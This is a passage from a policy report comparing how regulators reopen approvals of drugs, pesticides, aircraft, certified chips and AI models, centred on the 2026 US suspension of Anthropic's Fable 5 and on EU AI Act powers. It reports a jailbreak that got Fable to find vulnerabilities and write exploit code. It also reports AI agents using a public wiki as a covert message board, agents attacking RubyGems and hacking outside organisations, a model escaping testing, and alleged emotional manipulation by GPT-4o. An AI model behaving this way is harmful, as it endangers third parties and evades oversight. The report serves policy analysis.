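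Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, or one for every 74 medicines approved. Reopening a drug's approval therefore usually changes what doctors know about the drug without removing it from the market. Events were about 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence, and 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision. The study could not show whether the early evidence or the deadline caused the higher rates.

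*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a newer study, covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and reports later safety actions for 69.2% of them, with a median delay of 2.2 years. That rate is much higher than the one Downing and colleagues reported, but it includes ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had an event of the kinds that Downing and colleagues counted. Anyone who publishes a reversal rate for AI approvals will need to define carefully what counts as a reversal.

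Some dangers are found only because a company runs another trial. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older drug, naproxen, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it could prevent bowel polyps found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo.

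### Twelve years of Makena

Accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients if it improves an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. In 2011 the FDA used this route to approve Makena, a hormone injection for women who had already given birth prematurely. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA took this as a sign that babies would be healthier.

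The results of the confirmatory trial, which enrolled about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. Among women who received Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo, and the Makena group's babies were no healthier. According to the FDA, its drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, and the manufacturer requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The manufacturer, Covis, argued that the confirmatory trial had mostly enrolled women outside the United States who were at lower risk, and that the drug might still help women at higher risk. AI developers can make a similar objection when a new test does not resemble the way customers use their model.

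The outside experts voted 14–1 for removal, according to NPR's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* (2023). *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, two and a half years after first proposing to. This was about four years after the trial's results, and Makena stayed on sale the whole time. Fortune (2023) reports that the FDA had never before formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market, because earlier manufacturers had withdrawn theirs voluntarily.

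Congress had changed the procedure in December 2022, too late for the Makena hearing. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. The Act also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter process. The company receives an explanation, can meet the agency's head and appeal in writing, and can ask for an expert committee if none has yet considered the matter. According to an article on JD Supra, manufacturers can still expect an adequate opportunity to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

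### Pesticide reviews that run late

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years, even if no problem has been reported. It had until 1 October 2022 to complete its reviews of the 726 cases registered before October 2007, each covering one or more related ingredients. The EPA imposed new restrictions in 70% of the cases it decided on conventional pesticides and 51% of those on antimicrobial pesticides. It cancelled some or all uses in 120 cases, though these may include uses that manufacturers gave up for commercial rather than safety reasons.

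The EPA missed the deadline, and Congress moved it to 1 October 2026. By April 2023 the agency had not reached even an interim decision in 144 cases, a fifth of the total. It had decided an average of about 38 cases a year, but would have needed to decide about 48 a year to finish in 15 years. The EPA (2022) confirmed that pesticides could stay on the market while their reviews were unfinished.

Money is part of the problem. The EPA (2026) says that it based its timetable on receiving at least $166 million a year from Congress for its pesticide programme, but it received about $138 million for the 2025 financial year. Deadlines do appear to push the agency to finish decisions. It released its final decision on 4-CPA on 28 September 2026, days before the deadline (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). But a House farm bill would move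 the deadline again, to 2031. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, predicts that the agency and the industry would then ask for another five years.

The EPA can act on an urgent risk without waiting for a scheduled review. In August 2024 it suspended the weedkiller DCPA because of the danger to unborn babies, its first emergency order of that kind in almost 40 years. It had asked the manufacturer for the decisive thyroid study in 2013 and received it in 2022. Emergency powers are of limited use when the manufacturer controls the evidence and can take years to supply it.

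In the European Union, the approval of a pesticide's active substance expires after at most 10 years, and a renewal after at most 15, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under Article 21 of the pesticide regulation, the European Commission can also review an approval at any time in the light of new scientific and technical knowledge. It used this power in 2013 to restrict three neonicotinoid insecticides after new research on the danger to bees. The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta challenged the decision, but the EU's General Court upheld it in 2018. The court held that the Commission had to show only that later developments had invalidated the original conclusion, not that the insecticides were harming bees.

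An approval can outlast its original expiry date, because the Commission can extend it if the renewal is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) describes how the Commission extended the approval of the fungicide dimoxystrobin for a seventh time in 2021, then refused to renew it in 2023. PAN Europe, a campaign group that brought one of the resulting lawsuits, says some delays last up to ten years and blames manufacturers for submitting incomplete applications. It is an interested party, but manufacturers do have an incentive to delay. A manufacturer that earns €20 million a year from a substance gains another €20 million in sales for each year that the review is delayed.

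In November 2025 the General Court ruled on approval extensions for dimoxystrobin, boscalid and glyphosate. According to PAN Europe, the court treated extensions as exceptional and temporary, and expected the Commission to check whether the applicant had contributed to the delay. The group complains in *EU continues extending permits for some of the most toxic pesticides* that the Commission kept proposing extensions after the ruling. The Commission has also proposed approving some pesticides indefinitely, which Seed Daily says would need support from the European Parliament and member states. Indefinite approval would reduce the backlog and make regulators rely more on Article 21 to reopen approvals.

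### The 737 MAX between two crashes

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, normally stays valid indefinitely. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a fault in aircraft already in service, it usually leaves the certificate alone and issues an airworthiness directive, which orders airlines to inspect, repair or replace something. This works well for faults such as a cracked bracket, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed how it can fail when the fault lies in an assumption behind the original approval.

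In 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. Because the MAX had larger engines, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the nose to the airflow. Boeing gave MCAS much more authority over the aircraft in March 2016, but the FAA group that set pilot training did not learn of this until after the first crash. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the change. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737.

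On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. Within days the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. It then estimated that, without a software change, the MAX could have 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, as FlightGlobal reported when the analysis became public. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft over the next five months.

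An FAA office began to review its own approval of MCAS in January 2019. Its draft report, from February, found that Boeing had not broken the rules. The House committee saw this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since the aircraft had complied with them and was still unsafe.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China and many other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that FAA engineers recommended grounding it while investigators compared the crashes, but headquarters overruled them. On the evening of 12 March the FAA said that its data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the fleet the next afternoon, after satellite data and a part from the wreckage linked the two crashes. The other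 countries had required evidence that the MAX was safe, rather than waiting as the FAA did for evidence of a danger.

Boeing had to show that the grounded aircraft were safe to fly again, which took 20 months. This time the FAA checked compliance itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing, according to HSToday. The wider inspection also found faults unrelated to MCAS, such as electrical wires that ran too close together in about a dozen places. In the worst case, damage to these wires could have caused a pilot to lose control of the aircraft. A regulator that reopens Linnet's approval because of its hacking ability should therefore check whether the same weak testing missed anything else.

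In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work for the agency, banned undue pressure on those employees, and extended protection for whistleblowers. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and to use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots react. The Act did not give type certificates an expiry date.

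The Act also required the FAA to start writing stricter rules by the end of 2022 on when a changed design needs a new certificate. That work has gone slowly. In July 2026 an advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, was still recommending definitions of basic terms such as "substantial change" in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule carries the same risk for AI, because a series of small changes to an approved model could end, as the 737's did, in a product whose combined differences from the original nobody has examined.

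The FAA's methods for assessing faults in aircraft already in service have also drawn criticism. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had not updated its main guidance on these assessments in over a decade, and asked it to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet. Accident investigators quoted in AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* thought the FAA's assessment of a later engine problem "relied too heavily on human judgement".

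### Certificates for security products

Makers of security products expect attackers to improve, so the products' certificates have fixed terms. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. A certificate normally lasts five years, about as long as the longest certificates under the EU AI Act. When it expires, the module moves to a "historical" list. Federal agencies can keep using the module in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not choose it for new ones. If the authorities revoke a certificate, agencies have to stop using the module.

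Common Criteria, an international standard for a wider range of security products, also generally uses five-year certificates. Under its reassessment procedure for unchanged products, evaluators repeat the search for weaknesses with current attack methods and reuse the rest of the original evaluation. This procedure would suit Linnet in September almost exactly.

Neither system caught the most serious known fault in certified chips. RSA, a common encryption method, depends on two large secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product N is public, and security rests on the difficulty of working out p and q from it. In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon did not choose its primes freely. Every prime had the form

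p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of the first 126 primes for keys of the usual 2,048-bit length, and k and a are whole numbers that vary from key to key. The chips used this shortcut because it produced primes quickly. It also left so few possibilities that an attacker could recover p from N with a known algebraic technique. The researchers called the flaw ROCA.

Both primes leave a power of 65537 as their remainder on division by M, so N does too, and a random number almost never would. So anybody could check a public key for the flaw in a fraction of a second, without the chip or its secret code. The library had been in use since at least 2012, in chips certified under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria. A five-year renewal would have helped only if the evaluators had thought to look for this pattern.

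Estonia learned of the flaw at the end of August 2017. It affected about 800,000 identity cards, which Estonians use to sign documents, bank and vote online. The government restricted access to the public keys but left the cards working, including for online voting in October's local elections. The discoverers estimated at the time that breaking one key would cost tens of thousands of dollars, but other cryptographers then found faster methods. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) mentions a possible cost of $2,000 per key, and reports the prime minister's statement that news of the flaw's worldwide reach had drawn attention to it.

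On 3 November Estonia suspended the digital certificates on some 760,000 cards. These certificates, which are separate from the chips' safety certificates, tie a key to a person. Without them the cards no longer worked online, but according to SC Magazine they remained valid as physical identity documents. Engineers had already prepared an update that switched the same chips to a different encryption method. A month later people had updated around 330,000 cards, from their own computers or in person, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) from RIA, the country's information-system authority.

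### Delay and the burden of proof

The speed of these responses varied enormously.

| Case | What reopened the approval | Delay | Who had to prove what | Status meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | A failed trial that the FDA had required | About four years from the result | The FDA had to show only that the benefit was unconfirmed | On sale |
| US pesticides | A 15-year schedule, or an urgent risk | A fifth of cases undecided after more than 15 years | The manufacturer must show that the product meets the standard | On sale unless suspended |
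| EU pesticides | Expiry, or new knowledge | Up to ten years late, according to PAN Europe | The applicant at renewal; the Commission in an early review | On sale under extensions |
| 737 MAX | Two crashes | Four and a half months from the first crash, three days from the second | The FAA before the grounding, Boeing after it | Flying, then grounded |
| Estonian cards | Outside research | About nine weeks | Anyone could check a key | Working, then suspended for online use |

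These prominent cases are not a representative sample, but the burden of proof explains less of the delay than one might expect. Pesticide manufacturers bear the burden of proof and still gain years of extra sales, because their products stay on the market until the regulator finishes. The FDA had to prove very little about Makena and still took four years, mostly on procedure. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would therefore do little for Linnet's victims if Linnet could stay on sale, unrestricted, until someone reached a decision.

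Estonia acted faster than the FAA partly because it had an easy test for the flaw and a remedy for most cardholders. It could also suspend one use of the cards without cancelling them. Once the FAA doubted that pilots could cope with MCAS, it had no similar partial measure, and grounding hundreds of aircraft is expensive. A regulator is likely to hesitate longer when its only effective response is the most drastic one.

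### What AI regulators could borrow

The drug law's wording on new test methods would transfer directly to AI. The EU Code has a similar trigger but leaves the first decision to the developer, while the FDA can act on its own.

The "historical" list would also work well for AI. If a developer missed the deadline for reassessing Linnet, existing customers could keep using it at their own risk for a limited time, but the developer could not sell it to new ones. The hospital that had rebuilt its appointments system would have time to find a replacement, and the developer would lose money by delaying. A serious finding would still warrant immediate suspension.

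Accelerated approval suits models whose developers cannot yet supply strong evidence of safety. A regulator could allow a limited release on condition that an independent team has already begun a longer evaluation, with a date for the result and a short procedure for ending the approval if the result is bad. That procedure has to be ready beforehand, as Makena's four-year withdrawal shows. Many models stay in service for less than four years, so a withdrawal that slow would often come after the model was no longer sold.

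A regulator needs enough staff to carry out its scheduled reviews. If it must review 60 models every year but can finish only 45, it will be 15 reviews behind after one year and 30 behind after two. It would do better to review the most capable models on time and give the rest longer terms than to promise annual reviews for all and grant extensions.

Customers can prepare too. In *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, Schneier (2017) quotes recommendations that Estonia depend less on a single identity system and choose systems whose algorithms it can replace. A regulator could suspend Linnet much more easily if a hospital using it could switch to another supplier's model within a week. That model would have to be different enough not to share Linnet's fault.

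Other regulators' ways of gathering evidence are harder to copy. Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with patients who took a placebo, and crash investigators have flight recorders and wreckage. Victims of a model's misuse may have no comparable evidence, so AI regulators cannot rely on reports of harm to know when to re-examine a model. They will depend more on outsiders with new tests, as Estonia did.

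They may also have less power to stop use, because a downloaded copy of Linnet would keep working. By contrast, an airline cannot secretly keep a grounded aircraft in regular service, and any Makena left in pharmacies after its withdrawal would eventually have expired.

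## Whether a released model can be withdrawn

A finding against Linnet achieves little if Linnet keeps running, and whether anyone can stop it depends mostly on who holds the weights. When a company runs a model on its own servers, customers send in text and get text back, but the weights never leave those servers, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The company can end all use of such a model within hours, as the US government made Anthropic do in June 2026.

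### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, the two models shared the same weights. Mythos had looser safeguards, and only trusted partners who defend software got access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company, the US government, AISI and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned that people would probably find some eventually.

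Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a narrower way around Fable's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The product had not changed since Tuesday, but this was new knowledge about it, and it concerned the safeguards rather than the weights. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

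On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

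The government never published its full reasons. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

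Officials may also have had older grievances. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. By then, Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on an agreed list and was fighting the Pentagon in court. Amazon's discovery prompted the order, but it is unclear how much the decision depended on it.

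Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. No developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

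The objection is strong about harm, because disabling Fable prevents little of it if an intruder can get the same help elsewhere. It is weaker about whether the safeguards worked, because someone who gets past a filter to reach something harmless may be close to reaching something worse, and the government could reasonably want to check. Anthropic answered that it had set the filter to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that the Amazon technique had only got through requests within that margin.

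### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that Fable refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the suspension is harder to justify in hindsight.

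Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their tests. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

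### Notice, evidence, proof and appeal

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. On either account, only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order, and customers had no warning.

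The government disclosed very little evidence. Anthropic says that the letter contained no specifics, that officials described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it had to work out for itself which report prompted the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. He did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

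He also did not state a standard of proof. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked what technical evaluations supported the decision, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that this kind of order does not need the multi-department review that an ordinary licence application gets.

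Companies had poor options for appeal. Section 4821 of the export-control statute (GovInfo edition) exempts these decisions from the usual federal requirements for public rulemaking and the usual form of judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets a company ask the bureau's Under Secretary to reconsider many kinds of decision, but in June the Under Secretary was Kessler, whose superior had signed the order.

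One customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued. It argued on 23 June that using a model over the internet is not an "export" because the user never receives the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review considers the government's contrary reading a considerable stretch, while Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court ruled on the question.

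Speed has something to be said for it, all the same. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. Let q be the probability that a reported danger is real, H the daily harm if it is real and the model stays up, and C the daily cost of switching the model off. A suspension is worthwhile while

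qH > C.

If the danger would cause $500 million of harm a day (H) and suspending the model costs $20 million a day (C), both invented figures, a 4% chance that the danger is real justifies switching the model off. Weak evidence can therefore be enough for the first day. But H should include only the harm that suspension would prevent. If intruders could do nine-tenths of it with other models, H falls to $50 million and the threshold rises to 40%. The most important test was therefore to compare Fable with other models, and Anthropic says it had already done some of this by the evening of the order.

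The June order had no end date, so the government did not have to finish that comparison quickly. A better rule would let a regulator suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after perhaps ten days unless the regulator had shown the developer its evidence and explained why the danger was specific to that model.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale could supply the missing threshold, though the companies drafting it sell the models it would be applied to. Each score would also need a date, because a jailbreak becomes less serious as other models gain the same capabilities.

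### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act sets out how the European Commission, acting mostly through the AI Office, can use the enforcement powers it has had since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

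One ground for an evaluation is a "qualified alert" from the Act's panel of independent scientists, who can send one when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. If Linnet's developer decided that September's method did not justify updating the Model Report, the panel could still bring the method to the Office's attention.

Under Article 93 the Commission can have a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines also apply to a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

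The Act borrows its procedural protections from the EU's general law on product safety.

| | US order of 12 June | EU measure under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Normally at least ten working days to comment, less if the matter is urgent |
| Reasons | Nothing specific in the letter | The Commission must state its exact grounds |
| Threshold | None stated | "Serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it requires new safeguards; "necessary and appropriate" for a recall |
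| Review | The export bureau's own head | The EU's courts |
| Reach | Worldwide in practice | The EU market |

Read literally, Article 93 oddly sets a higher threshold for the Commission to require a new filter than to recall the whole model, although the courts would also expect a recall to be proportionate.

The Commission started cautiously, sending its first formal requests for information in late August to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal talks with the AI Office. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

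That day, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen writes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

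By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, because most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and a model still under test may not have been. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal or recall by early December.

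Staffing may limit what the regulator attempts. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code of Practice had wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

### Three bills in Congress

American law has no comparable procedure. By early December, members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

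Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Linnet would have passed in January, so the important question in its case is what the regulator could do with that approval in September.

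The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could run September's method on Linnet as soon as the method appeared, without waiting for the developer to report. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Until Congress acts, the government can still use the export rules. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

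### Weights that people have already downloaded

None of these powers would switch off an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy with no connection to the developer and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week, and copies stayed in circulation despite Meta's takedown notices.

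Anthropic brought Fable back by adding a filter on its own servers, which every request has to pass through. This would not work for a released model either, because anyone running downloaded weights can leave out any filter and train away the model's own refusals.

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it also means getting back the copies people already have. A developer that had published Linnet's weights could obey a withdrawal order by taking down the file, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

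This also limits what an order against a hosted model can achieve. One of the models that reproduced Fable's result was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had published the weights of the original Kimi K2 in 2025. If an intruder can get the same help from an open-weight model, switching off the hosted one mainly affects lawful users.

A verdict against an open-weight Linnet would still have some effect. Regulators could tell cloud companies to stop offering it and model-sharing sites to remove it. Sites could recognise exact copies by their fingerprints, but not compressed or slightly retrained ones. Large models are also expensive to run, and a criminal without suitable machines would have to rent some. Renting 24 chips would cost $72 an hour at the prices used earlier, which would deter a teenager more than an organised gang.

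An order to stop hosting a model affects ordinary users more than criminals. Suppose 90% of Linnet's ordinary users and 40% of its intruders rely on hosted copies, and half of those intruders get their own copy after the shutdown. The order then cuts off 90% of ordinary users but only 20% of intruders. It may still be right if the intruders who use hosted copies are the least skilled and the most numerous, but a regulator should estimate both percentages first.

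Warning users is easier than withdrawing a model. A hospital that runs its own copy of Linnet could disconnect it from other systems once it knew about September's result. The warning would also help hospitals that had never used Linnet, because they would learn what intruders could now do and could repair their networks. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos first to companies that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. A regulator should give defenders a short head start before publishing the details of a new method.

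A verdict can also decide who pays for the harm, although the developer's defence may be stronger for downloaded copies than for hosted ones.

Since nobody can undo a release, the best time to use a verdict is before it. A developer could host Linnet for two years and publish the weights only if nothing serious had emerged. If tools that overturn a verdict arrive once every five years on average, the chance that at least one arrives within those two years is

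1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%.

During the two-year delay, a third of such cases would come to light while the developer could still act. Researchers and small companies would have to wait that long for a model they could run and study themselves, and by then it would be well behind the best hosted models. The delay is worthwhile for a model near a dangerous threshold, but hard to justify for one far below it.

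### What users lose

Withdrawing a model harms people who did nothing wrong. Legion said that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The loss of Mythos also weakened allied countries' defences against hackers, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, objects that the government imposed and lifted the controls without consulting customers. It advises customers to negotiate contracts that cover a government-ordered shutdown of a model, including help moving to another one.

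The retirement of GPT-4o involved a different kind of loss. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again in about two weeks. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is a few hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

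Many users were attached to the model's manner, and some relied on it for companionship or emotional support. A newer model with better test scores did not replace what they had lost. Businesses that had built products on the model had months longer to switch.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for commercial reasons, and no regulator had found it unsafe. A safety withdrawal would have had the same effect on users attached to the model, probably with less notice. The families suing OpenAI allege that GPT-4o manipulated people emotionally. If they are right, the model was harming some of the users who would suffer most from its removal, and a regulator could not simply count their attachment as a reason to keep it. The regulator could require the developer to warn these users, stop new sign-ups and phase out the model over several weeks, with human support for those who need it.

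A danger like Linnet's may not allow weeks of delay, but a regulator can often block the dangerous ability and leave the rest. The hospital needs Linnet to reschedule appointments, not to break into networks. The export rules let Lutnick control who could use Fable, but he was concerned about what it would do for them. If the rules had let him restrict particular functions, he could have made Anthropic send every cybersecurity request to a weaker model while officials examined Amazon's report. Security teams would have lost a good tool for two weeks, but most other customers would hardly have noticed.
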